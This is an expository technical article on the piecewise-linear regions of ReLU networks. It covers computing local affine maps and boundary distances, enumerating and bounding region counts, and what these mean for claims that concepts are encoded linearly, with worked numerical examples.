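# Linear regions of ReLU networks and what their size means for claims that concepts are encoded linearly

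## Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces, and which claim about concepts is in question

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network that alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Whatever its weights, such a network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided pieces and computes one exact linear formula on each. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, also use "linear" to describe how a network represents concepts such as "this picture shows a cat" or "this sentence is French". Sometimes they add that the encoding is locally linear. Judging that claim requires knowing what the pieces are and which of several kinds of linearity the claim is about.

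A ReLU network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds its own constant, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so the neuron is on if z is positive and off otherwise. Neurons that share inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

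Before the ReLU, a layer computes Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant, though most papers call both "linear", as in "linear region". A layer with 500 neurons outputs 500 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that the points for different cats are close together in this space because they all lie far along directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness".

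### One pattern, one affine map

Composing two affine maps gives another affine map: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). A network without activation functions is therefore a single affine map, however many layers it has (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*).

ReLU prevents this collapse, but only by switching neurons on and off. Take one particular input, go through the first layer, and write 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. Put these digits on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix D₁. Multiplying by D₁ keeps the pre-activations of the neurons that are on and zeroes the rest, which is exactly what ReLU does for this input, so the first layer's output is D₁(W₁x + b₁). Do the same with D₂ in the next layer. For a network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) the result is

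f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The complete list of ones and zeros is the input's activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern have the same D₁ and D₂, so on those inputs the network is exactly an affine map, with one matrix and one constant. The matrix, W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, is the network's Jacobian, which contains the first derivatives of its output with respect to its input. It changes only when the pattern changes. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for any number of layers.

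*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer's pre-activations are x, y and −y, and its outputs after the ReLU are h₁, h₂ and h₃. The second layer's pre-activations are −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃. The network's output is the second layer's first output minus its second plus its third.

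For the input x = 1, y = 3, the first layer has pre-activations 1, 3 and −3, so its first two neurons are on, the third is off, and its outputs are 1, 3 and 0. The second layer has pre-activations 2, 3 and 0, so again the first two neurons are on and the third is off. The network's output is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. For any x and y that give the same pattern of on and off neurons, the output is (−x + y) − y = −x. The pattern holds wherever x is positive and y is larger than x, so the six-neuron network is the function −x on that whole wedge of the plane.

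### Activation regions and linear regions

The wedge is an activation region, the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that activation regions are always convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. Each first-layer neuron is on to one side of a flat cut through input space, so fixing which of these neurons are on leaves a convex set. Within that set, the second layer's pre-activations are affine in the input, so its neurons also make flat cuts, and the same argument applies to each later layer. A later neuron's boundary can bend only where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The proof covers every piecewise linear activation function, including leaky ReLU, which scales negative numbers down instead of setting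 them to zero.

When an input crosses from one region into the next, some neuron's pre-activation passes through zero. The two affine maps agree along the boundary, so the output is continuous there and only its slope changes.

The slope sometimes stays the same from one activation region to the next, so linear regions are defined separately. A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network's output is one affine function, regardless of which neurons are active. Hanin and Rolnick obtain these regions by removing every input where the gradient is discontinuous and taking the connected parts that remain. A linear region need not be convex. Each one is, apart from its boundary, a union of activation regions, so there are always at least as many activation regions as linear regions.

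The six-neuron network shows both facts. Its output is −y on three adjacent activation regions, which merge into a single linear region that wraps around a corner. The points (−3, −1) and (3, 2) are both in this region, with outputs 1 and −2. Their midpoint, (0, 0.5), is outside it, because the output there is 0, whereas −y would be −0.5.

The merger just described depends on hand-picked weights, several of them exactly zero. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for almost all choices of weights, two activation regions have different gradients as long as every layer keeps at least one neuron on. Regions can still merge where every neuron in a layer is off. Sudjianto and colleagues draw a toy network in which this happens, with two neurons in the first hidden layer and four in the second. The first layer cuts a square of inputs into quarters. The second cuts one quarter into eleven parts and two others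 into five each, and it leaves the last quarter whole because both first-layer neurons are off there. Around the centre of the square, all four second-layer neurons are off, so the output depends only on the last bias and is the same constant in the part of each quarter near the centre. The four activation regions that meet there therefore form one linear region.

The two notions will usually give similar counts for a trained network of ordinary size, but papers mix up the names. Huchette and colleagues call activation regions "linear regions". *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) explicitly assumes that the two are the same and warns that this assumption can fail. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use. Their own small example has seven, five, four or three regions depending on the definition, and the count of seven includes two patterns that occur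 only along a line. The activation region is mostly the safer unit for questions about concepts, because a linear region depends only on the network's final output, and a hidden layer's activations may change slope where the final output does not.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) says that networks represent each concept as a direction in activation space, and that this direction is the same for all inputs. On its face, the hypothesis has nothing to do with these pieces, and it would make sense for a network with no ReLU. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, up from 16 two years earlier.

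Lee and colleagues, following Smith (2024), distinguish a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. ("Feature" in this literature means roughly what "concept" means here.) The strong form is testable and looks false. Some language models, for example, lay out the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was never among those claimed to be linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the LRH a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

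Two tools draw on the hypothesis. One is the linear probe, a classifier or regressor of the form w·h + b, where h is a layer's activation vector and a researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. If a concept is a direction, how far h lies along it measures how strongly the concept is present, and a probe can detect this. A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of concept. Lee and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that distinguished black stones from white were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

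Steering means adding a vector to a layer's activations to change what the model does. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge. Steering relies on the LRH's claim that a concept has the same direction for all inputs, because if the direction differed from one input to the next, no single vector would work for all of them.

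A good probe does not by itself determine a steering vector, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why. Measuring one coordinate of activation space in units half as large doubles the number for a given displacement along it, but a probe's weight on that coordinate must be halved to give the same reading. Because the two change in opposite ways, a researcher who wants to convert one into the other must choose a notion of length and angle, which the linear representation hypothesis does not supply.

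### Three statements about linearity

"This concept is linear in this network" can mean at least three things:

1. A probe's reading is an affine function of the activations in the layer it reads.
2. The concept's readout is an affine function of the network's input, or of the activations in an earlier layer.
3. The network's output responds affinely to a change made at a layer.

In the six-neuron network, a probe can be linear in the first layer's activations without being linear in the input. One such probe reads h₁, the output of the neuron whose pre-activation is x. It is linear in the activations by construction, but as a function of the input it equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has a kink at x = 0. The probe h₂ − h₃ is also linear in the activations, but it equals y over the entire plane and has no kink at any region boundary. A researcher could not tell from the probes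 alone which one has the kink.

A change can also be made at a layer. If the input is again (1, 3) and we add an amount a to h₁, the output is −1 − a until a reaches 2. At that point a second-layer neuron switches off, and the output stays at −3 for any larger a.

A claim about a probe and the layer it reads rests on the probe's accuracy over a dataset. It doesn't involve linear regions, even if the map from input to activations is highly nonlinear. A claim about how the probe's output varies with the input does involve regions, which are determined by the neurons up to and including the layer the probe reads. A claim about steering involves regions of activation space, determined by the neurons in the layers after the change. A concept's readout could easily be linear over a long stretch of inputs while its steering response stops being linear after a very small change.

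Published claims about readout from an earlier layer can be very broad. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on language models in which a single affine map takes an earlier layer's activations for many subjects (such as countries) to the last layer's activations for the corresponding objects (their capitals). This worked for relations whose two terms often occur together in the training text, but failed for rarer ones, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive.

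"Local" linearity can refer to something other than activation regions. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) report strong local and weak global linearity in 46 image models, using "local" to mean within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or photographs of raised fingers. For a change such as two to three, they pair similar images of each number, take the differences between their activation vectors, and test whether those differences point the same way more than chance would predict. They did in every case within one kind of picture, but in only 46.9% of cases between kinds, and in only 18.3% for the change from dry to wet. Even slight agreement can pass this test. In one model, the direction from images of dots passed with an average cosine of 0.04 with the changes in images of fingers, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The kinds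 of picture are also groups that people chose by subject, and nothing ties them to the boundaries of activation regions.

"Locally" could also mean in a neighbourhood of one input, as it does in mathematics. Inside an activation region, every linear readout from a ReLU network is exactly affine in the input. This holds for any concept and any linear probe, even in an untrained network with random weights. The response to steering is also affine until a later neuron switches. Since this is guaranteed for any concept, what does a finding of local linearity tell us about a particular network, and how large must the neighbourhood be for the finding to be informative?

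## Finding the region and the affine map around one input

For any single input to a ReLU network, one can compute the activation region around it, the affine map that applies there and the distance to the region's nearest edge. The results are exact apart from rounding, so they show how far the guaranteed linearity extends from that input. The steps are:

1. Run the input x through the network and keep every neuron's pre-activation, z.
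2. Record the activation pattern as the diagonal matrices of ones and zeros, Dₗ for each hidden layer l.
3. Mask the weight matrices and multiply them. Within the region, layer l's pre-activations are Aₗx + βₗ. Start with A₁ = W₁ and β₁ = b₁. For each later layer, Aₗ = WₗDₗ₋₁Aₗ₋₁ and βₗ = WₗDₗ₋₁βₗ₋₁ + bₗ. At the output layer, A and β are the W and b of the network's affine map.
4. Write one inequality per neuron. If g is the neuron's row of Aₗ and β its entry in βₗ, a point u must satisfy g·u + β ≥ 0 if the neuron is on and g·u + β ≤ 0 if it is off. The points that satisfy all the inequalities make up the activation region.
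5. For each neuron, divide |z| by ‖g‖, the length of g. The smallest result is the distance to the boundary.

The vector g is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input, so step 5 amounts to

distance to the boundary = min over all neurons of |z| / ‖∇z‖.

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves step 3 by induction over the layers, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves the distance formula. If you only need W and b, you can skip the matrix products. W is the Jacobian (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020, *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*), so automatic differentiation gives it directly, and b is then f(x) − Wx.

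### A worked example with three neurons

The example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer has two neurons, with pre-activations a₁ = x₁ − x₂ and a₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2. The second layer has one neuron, with pre-activation c = ReLU(a₁) + ReLU(a₂) − 1, and the output is y = ReLU(c).

At the input (2, 1), a₁, a₂ and c all equal 1, so all three neurons are on and the masks change nothing. The first layer's rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1), with constants 0 and −2. The second layer adds the two rows to get (2, 0), with constant 0 − 2 − 1 = −3, so c = 2x₁ − 3. Because the last neuron is on, y = c. At (2, 1) this formula gives 1, which matches the network's output.

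That last comparison is quick and catches real mistakes. For example, Sattelberg and colleagues work through a two-neuron network whose formula gives −x − y when both neurons are on, but they print −x − y + 1, apparently because they left out the output bias of −1.

The region around (2, 1) consists of the points where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ − 2 ≥ 0 and 2x₁ − 3 ≥ 0. It is a wedge that opens to the right, with its tip cut off at x₁ = 1.5. The three gradients have lengths 1.414, 1.414 and 2, so (2, 1) is 0.707 from the line a₁ = 0, 0.707 from a₂ = 0 and 0.5 from c = 0. The nearest boundary point is therefore (1.5, 1), where c reaches zero.

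Repeating the calculation for other inputs gives the whole plane:

| a₁ | a₂ | c | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 2x₁ − 3 |
| on | off | on | x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
| off | on | on | x₁ + x₂ − 3 |
| on | on | off | 0 |
| on | off | off | 0 |
| off | on | off | 0 |
| off | off | off | 0 |

Three neurons could have eight on/off patterns, but only seven occur here. Neuron c can't be on while a₁ and a₂ are both off, because c is then −1. Sattelberg and colleagues' network has a similar gap. Its two pre-activations are x + y + 1 and x + y, so the second can't be positive while the first is negative.

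The plane therefore has seven activation regions but only four linear regions, because the four activation regions where y = 0 meet at the point (1, 1) and together form one linear region.

In a large network, finding the hidden neurons' gradients takes the most computation. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee (not the Lee who surveyed the linear representation hypothesis), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) avoid a separate backward pass for each neuron by freezing the activation pattern, which makes the network affine. They run the frozen network on an input of all zeros, and then, for each input coordinate, on an input with 1 in that place and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting a neuron's value at the zero input from its value at each of the other inputs gives the entries of its gradient. In the example, with both first-layer neurons held on, c is −3 at (0, 0), −1 at (1, 0) and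 −3 at (0, 1), so its gradient is (2, 0).

With D input coordinates, this method takes D + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, training steps that use all these gradients ran about 12 times faster with this method than with backpropagation. But for colour photographs with about 270,000 input values, Lee and colleagues judged that the exact distance would take too much computation without a cluster of GPUs.

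### Why the distance is exact

The inequalities in step 4 describe the flat cuts that make an activation region a convex polytope, which here means a flat-sided convex set that may extend to infinity.

Moving along g changes g·u fastest, by ‖g‖ per unit of distance. Bringing a pre-activation of z to zero therefore takes a step of at least |z| / ‖g‖. The smallest of these values across all pre-activations is the radius at which a growing ball around the input first touches a cut.

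The smallest distance in the list is always correct, even in later layers, where a neuron's boundary bends. A neuron's frozen formula holds until some other neuron switches, and that neuron then has a smaller distance. The other numbers in the list may not be distances to actual boundaries. For example, the formula treats the boundary of c as the straight line 2x₁ − 3 = 0, which is correct only while a₁ and a₂ are both on. At the input (4, 3.8), c is 5, and the formula puts its boundary 2.5 away, at (1.5, 3.8). But a₁ is off at that point, and the true value of c there is 2.3. This error doesn't affect the minimum, because a₁ equals 0.2 at (4, 3.8) and switches after a step of only 0.141.

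The distance also depends on the norm used to measure a step. Croce and colleagues prove the formula for a family of norms, each with its own way of measuring the gradient. Work on adversarial images often measures a step by its largest change in any one coordinate. The distance is then |z| divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which puts all three neurons 0.5 away from (2, 1). If we instead measure a step by the sum of its absolute changes, the distance is |z| divided by the gradient's largest absolute entry, which gives 1, 1 and 0.5.

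Where regions merge, the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance to a change in the output's slope, as Lee and colleagues note. (They call activation regions "linear regions" and linear regions "complete linear regions".) For example, at (0.5, 1) all three neurons are off. Both a₁ and a₂ switch 0.354 away, but the output stays at zero until (1.5, 1), 1 unit away. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the same formula for the distance to the boundary where the output's gradient jumps, which is correct only if no regions have merged nearby.

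For a claim about a probe or about steering, the minimum should cover only the neurons that affect that claim. The readout of a probe on the first layer stays affine within 0.707 of the input (2, 1), because c is computed after that layer and doesn't affect the probe. For steering at the first layer, the procedure starts with that layer's activations as the input. These are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, and c = h₁ + h₂ − 1, so the boundary is 0.707 away in activation space. The two distances are equal only by coincidence, since they are measured in different spaces.

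The same geometry sometimes gives the distance an input must move before a classifier changes its answer. Croce and colleagues use the local affine map to compute the distance to the decision boundary, then compare it with the distance to the region boundary. If the decision boundary is nearer, the computed distance is exact. For example, suppose a probe reports a concept as present whenever y exceeds 0.5. From (2, 1), the map 2x₁ − 3 reaches 0.5 at x₁ = 1.75, which is 0.25 away and inside the region, so no shorter step can change the answer. If the computed decision boundary lies beyond the region boundary, the calculation guarantees only that the answer stays the same up to the region boundary.

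### Distance along a direction and other meanings of size

Researchers often care about changes in one direction, such as adding a steering vector or moving from one image towards another. Let d be a unit vector in that direction. After a step of length t, a neuron's pre-activation is z + t(∇z·d), which reaches zero at t = −z / (∇z·d). The smallest positive t over all neurons is the distance to the region's boundary in that direction. If ∇z·d = 0, the neuron's pre-activation stays constant along this path within the region, so the neuron doesn't switch there.

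From (2, 1) in the direction (0, 1), a₁ reaches zero at t = 1, and a₂ reaches zero at t = −1, behind the starting point. The value of c does not change because its gradient is (2, 0). The boundary is therefore 1 away in this direction, twice the distance to the nearest edge.

Beyond the boundary, at (2, 2.5), the old map 2x₁ − 3 still gives 1, but the network outputs 1.5. There, a₁ is off and the correct map is y = x₁ + x₂ − 3. Both maps give 1 at the crossing point (2, 2), so a test exactly on the boundary would not reveal the change.

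This calculation takes much less work than finding the nearest edge, because it needs only the product ∇z·d for each neuron, not the whole gradient. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, get these products by passing d through the masked layers alongside the input in a single forward pass. They then step over the boundary and repeat to list the regions along a line and their lengths. They use these lengths to calculate how far the network's output departs from a straight line.

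Lee and colleagues instead use a binary search along the direction. They try a step and check whether the activation pattern has changed. If it hasn't, they try a longer step, since the region is convex and so contains the whole segment up to that point. If it has, they try a shorter one.

The "size" of a region can mean several things. The region around (2, 1) has infinite area, and it covers 3.25 of the 9 units of area in the square where both inputs run from 0 to 3. A ball of any radius fits inside the region if its centre is far enough to the right, but the largest ball centred on the input has a radius of only 0.5. The edge is 0.5 away to the left and 1 away upwards, and there is no edge to the right. A region's volume is therefore a poor guide to whether a local claim survives a useful change to a particular input. Judging that requires the distance from the input to the edge, preferably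 along the direction of the change.

These measures can differ far more in high dimensions. For a random unit direction d among n input dimensions, ∇z·d is typically around ‖∇z‖/√n, so a given neuron's boundary is roughly √n times further away along d than at its nearest point, or about 28 times further for an input of 784 pixels. The distance to the nearest edge of a region is therefore a conservative estimate of how far the region extends along most directions. It is less clear that this helps with a concept direction, which is hardly random.

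### What goes wrong in practice

If a pre-activation is exactly zero, the input lies on a boundary and fits more than one activation pattern, as *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) notes. Its distance to the boundary is then zero whichever pattern one picks. Croce and colleagues set such inputs aside because they have no volume. That works in theory, but on a computer, rounding can give a tiny pre-activation the wrong sign, and the procedure then describes a neighboring region.

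In the example, moving left from (2, 1) leads to a tie of this kind at (1, 1), where a₁ and a₂ reach zero together. Rounding may make one switch just before the other, so that a program reports an extra region that the line does not enter. A zero gradient causes a different numerical problem. When a₁ and a₂ are both off, c is −1 and its gradient is (0, 0), so the formula divides by zero. The correct result is infinity, because c cannot switch anywhere in that region.

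Earlier studies often counted regions by comparing patterns at equally spaced points along a line, which makes thin regions easy to miss. For example, moving left from (2, 1) in steps of 1.1 goes from x₁ = 2 to x₁ = 0.9 and skips the small triangle between 1 and 1.5, where a₁ and a₂ are on and c is off. Gamba and colleagues' method mostly solves this problem by computing the length of each step, but it still needs a minimum step because it could otherwise get stuck on the boundary it has just reached. They set this minimum to one millionth, in double precision, and 2% of the regions they found were no longer than that. Hanin and Rolnick avoid steps altogether for their small networks by starting with the whole line and computing where each successive layer splits it.

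Max pooling adds boundaries that cannot be found from the signs of the ReLU neurons. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each group, so its slope can change when a different value becomes the largest. The network is still piecewise affine, but a program that checks only the ReLU neurons may overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary. For a group whose largest value is zᵢ, the missing inequalities are zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ 0 for every other member zⱼ, and each one's boundary is at a distance of |zᵢ − zⱼ| / ‖∇zᵢ − ∇zⱼ‖. Lee and colleagues suggest replacing max pooling with average pooling, which is affine and adds no boundaries. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) gives the local matrices for both kinds of pooling, and its formulation also covers skip connections, which carry one layer's output past the layers that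 follow.

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using a mean and a variance. In inference mode these are stored constants, so the operation is affine. In training mode the layer computes them from the current batch, so the output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch and is no longer piecewise affine. Wei and colleagues therefore treat batch normalisation only in inference mode. PyTorch puts a newly built model in training mode by default, so it is easy to use the wrong mode by mistake.

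### Listing every region in a box

Finding the region around one input does not show how the rest of input space is divided. In principle one could test every activation pattern, but most patterns are impossible. In an example on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, eight neurons with two inputs have 256 patterns, of which only 37 occur anywhere in the plane.

The standard tool for ruling out on/off patterns that no input can produce is linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities, or determines that no point satisfies them all. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) describes a search that sets the neurons on or off one at a time and abandons a branch as soon as the inequalities have no common solution. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*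 (2025) also uses a tree search.

AffineLens, Wei and colleagues' program, works by moving from each region to its neighbours. The user first chooses a bounded domain, such as a box. For each region that the earlier layers have produced, the program then does the following:

1. It computes the next layer's affine map with the masked product.
2. It uses linear programs to find which of that layer's neurons have a boundary inside the region. The other neurons stay on or stay off throughout.
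3. It finds the piece that contains a known point, and then the centre of the largest ball that fits inside that piece, which serves as a safe interior point.
4. It crosses each face of the piece, checks that there is a region on the other side, and continues until it finds no new pieces.

This search finds every piece with nonzero volume. The starting region is convex, so a straight line can join any two pieces without leaving the region. If the line hits several boundaries at the same point, moving one end slightly makes it cross them one at a time, so it passes from piece to piece through shared faces.

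In the three-neuron example, with both inputs between 0 and 3, the first layer's two lines cut the square into four parts. In three of them c takes both signs, so each splits in two. In the fourth, c is always −1, so it stays whole, which makes seven regions in total. Wei and colleagues define affine regions as the result of merging neighbours that have the same map, which leaves four here. Their procedure has no merging step, so its counts are best read as counts of activation regions.

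The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of inputs. If m neurons of one layer have boundaries inside a region with n input dimensions, they can cut it into as many as C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For eight neurons and two inputs this is 1 + 8 + 28 = 37, as in Jane Street's example. Finding the neighbours of each piece takes up to about m linear programs. For L layers of width w, Wei and colleagues' worst-case bound on the number of linear programs grows like L·w^(nL+1), so the exponent contains the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers.

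A trained network with five inputs and a single layer of 64 neurons had 2,149,855 regions in the box they used. The method in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) also crosses faces to find neighbouring regions, but it processes separate branches of the search in parallel, with reported speeds over 150 times those of competing tools. It also handles points where unusually many boundaries meet, which most such programs assume do not occur. The team built it to prove the stability of control systems, and it still has to visit every region. For convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs, Wei and colleagues picked two input dimensions at random and drew only the regions in that plane.

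## Estimating how many regions a network has

Researchers often use the number of regions to measure how finely a network divides its input space, but published figures differ enormously. Some are the maximum over all choices of weights, while others are averages over random weights or counts from a trained network. For one architecture with 96 neurons and two inputs, these figures range from 41 to about 10²⁹. When an argument about local linearity relies on a region count, readers need to know which kind it is.

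The 96-neuron architecture has three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. It is the main example below because two sets of researchers trained it and counted its regions. N is the number of hidden neurons and n is the number of inputs.

### The largest possible number

A network with N neurons has at most 2^N activation regions, because each region has its own activation pattern and N neurons have 2^N possible on/off patterns. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives this as the simplest upper bound. For 96 neurons, it is about 7.9 × 10²⁸.

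With only two inputs, most of those patterns cannot occur. If all the neurons are in one hidden layer, the exact maximum is the sum that gave 37 regions for eight neurons in the previous section:

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n).

For 96 neurons and two inputs, the maximum is 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions. A layer reaches the maximum whenever its cuts are in general position, meaning that nudging them slightly would not change the number of regions. Randomly chosen weights and biases almost always satisfy this condition, so a network with one hidden layer typically has the maximum number of regions.

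Extra layers can raise the maximum a great deal, because a layer can fold its input space. Take one input, x, and p neurons, and combine the neurons' outputs like this:

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − …

The sum rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the second neuron switches on and the slope changes from 1 to −1, so the sum falls back to 0 at x = 2, then rises again, and so on. All p intervals of length 1 therefore land on the same interval between 0 and 1. The next layer can't tell them apart, and any cut it makes between 0 and 1 appears p times in the original input. (In the main text of Montúfar and colleagues, the constants put the kinks half a unit apart. The proof in their appendix has the version given here.)

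With n inputs, one can divide a layer of width w into n groups and let each group fold one coordinate ⌊w/n⌋ times, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This stacks ⌊w/n⌋ⁿ cubes on top of each other. In the construction of Montúfar and colleagues, every layer except the last folds in this way, and the last one cuts the remaining cube into as many pieces as the one-layer formula allows. For L layers of width w, with w at least n, the maximum is therefore at least

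⌊w/n⌋^(n(L−1)) × [C(w, 0) + … + C(w, n)].

In the example network, each of the first two layers has 16 neurons per input and stacks 16 × 16 = 256 squares on top of one another. The last layer's 32 lines cut the final square into 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. The network therefore has 256 × 256 × 529 = 34,668,544 regions, over 7,000 times as many as the same 96 neurons can make in one layer.

### The sawtooth

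The best-known example of folding has only one input. It comes from Matus Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). A compact version, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) writes out, starts from a "hat" made of three neurons:

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) + 2 ReLU(x − 1).

Between 0 and 1, the hat rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0. When a second copy takes the first hat's output as its input, it produces one complete tooth as the first hat rises and another as the first hat falls, because its input covers every value from 0 to 1 each time. Each further copy doubles the number of teeth, so k layers of three neurons give 2^(k−1) teeth.

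Hanin and Rolnick quote the size of this network as 3n + 4 neurons for 2ⁿ teeth, where n can be chosen freely and is unrelated to the inputs. The formula above gives the same total, with n + 1 layers of three neurons and one output neuron. For 1,024 teeth, that is 34 neurons. The function has 2,048 straight pieces between 0 and 1, and a network with one hidden layer would need at least 2,047 neurons to compute it, one for each kink.

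Even approximating a deep network's function can require exponentially more neurons in a shallower network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates Telgarsky's theorem that, for every large enough L, a network with on the order of L² layers and L² neurons computes a sawtooth that shallower networks can't closely approximate. Any network with at most L layers and 2^L neurons differs from this sawtooth by at least 1/32 on average over the interval from 0 to 1. The text also notes that the theorem does not show that training will find the compact deep network.

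Depth reduces the number of neurons needed, but the weights must still be large. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a function by a norm, roughly the total size of the weights needed to represent it, and proves that a sawtooth with 2^L pieces has a norm of at least (2^L − 1)·2^L at any depth. For the 2,048-piece sawtooth, this is about 4.2 million. By this measure, depth brings little or no benefit. Large weights are unavoidable because the function needs a slope of 2,048 to climb from 0 to 1 within 1/2,048 of a unit.

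### A tighter upper bound

The folding construction gives a number that some network reaches. To limit how much higher other networks could go, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use the fact that neurons that are off pass nothing on. If only k neurons of a layer are on in some region, that layer's output can vary in at most k directions there, and later layers can only cut the region along those directions. Once the network has lost a direction, later layers cannot recover it. The bound is

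the sum, over all allowed (j₁, …, j_L), of C(w₁, j₁) × C(w₂, j₂) × … × C(w_L, j_L),

where w₁, …, w_L are the layer widths. A choice is allowed if each j is no larger than n, its own layer's width, or w − j for any earlier layer. One can think of j as the number of neurons that are off, which leaves w − j directions for the layers after it.

The three-neuron network from the previous section is small enough to check. It has two inputs, a layer of two neurons and a layer of one. If j₁ = 0, there is one way to choose j₁ of the two first-layer neurons, and the second layer adds a factor of 2. If j₁ = 1, there are two ways, and the factor is again 2. If j₁ = 2, there is one way, and the second layer can't divide the region further, so the factor is 1. The total is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, which is the number of activation regions the network has.

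Serra and colleagues also draw a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons that has 20 regions. The 2^N bound and the best earlier formula, published by Montúfar in 2017, both give 64 for this network, while the newer formula gives 30.

The refinement makes no difference for the 96-neuron example, though. With two inputs and 32 neurons per layer, the number of inputs is always the tightest limit, so the sum reduces to 529³.

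| Two inputs, 96 neurons | Number of regions |
|---|---|
| All on/off patterns | about 7.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Three layers of 32, upper bound (Serra and colleagues) | 148,035,889 |
| Three layers of 32, reached by folding (Montúfar and colleagues) | 34,668,544 |
| One layer of 96, exact maximum | 4,657 |

The true maximum for the three-layer network is therefore known to within a factor of about 4.3.

The upper bound also depends on where the narrow layers are. Removing a neuron from an early layer lowers the bound at least as much as removing one from an equally wide later layer. If the first layer has a single neuron, every later cut is parallel to that neuron's cut, because the later layers' inputs all depend on that neuron's output. Serra and colleagues counted regions exactly in small networks trained on MNIST, with 22 neurons split between two hidden layers, and the counts varied with the split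 in much the same way as the bound.

### Why exact counts are rare

A formula for the maximum number of regions doesn't give the number in a particular network. The region-by-region search described earlier does, but only if there are few enough regions to visit. Stargalla and colleagues show that, in general, there is almost certainly no shortcut that finds the total without visiting them all.

Even for a network with one hidden layer, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under six different definitions of a region. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and few computer scientists expect a fast method for that. It is still unknown whether a fast method could approximate the count well for one hidden layer.

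Telling whether a network has more than one linear region, meaning that it isn't a single affine map, is NP-hard even with two hidden layers. The proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs. If no assignment of the variables makes the formula true, the network outputs zero everywhere. Otherwise, the output has a small bump at the corner of the unit cube that corresponds to a satisfying assignment. A fast test for a second linear region would therefore also quickly determine whether a given logical formula can be made true.

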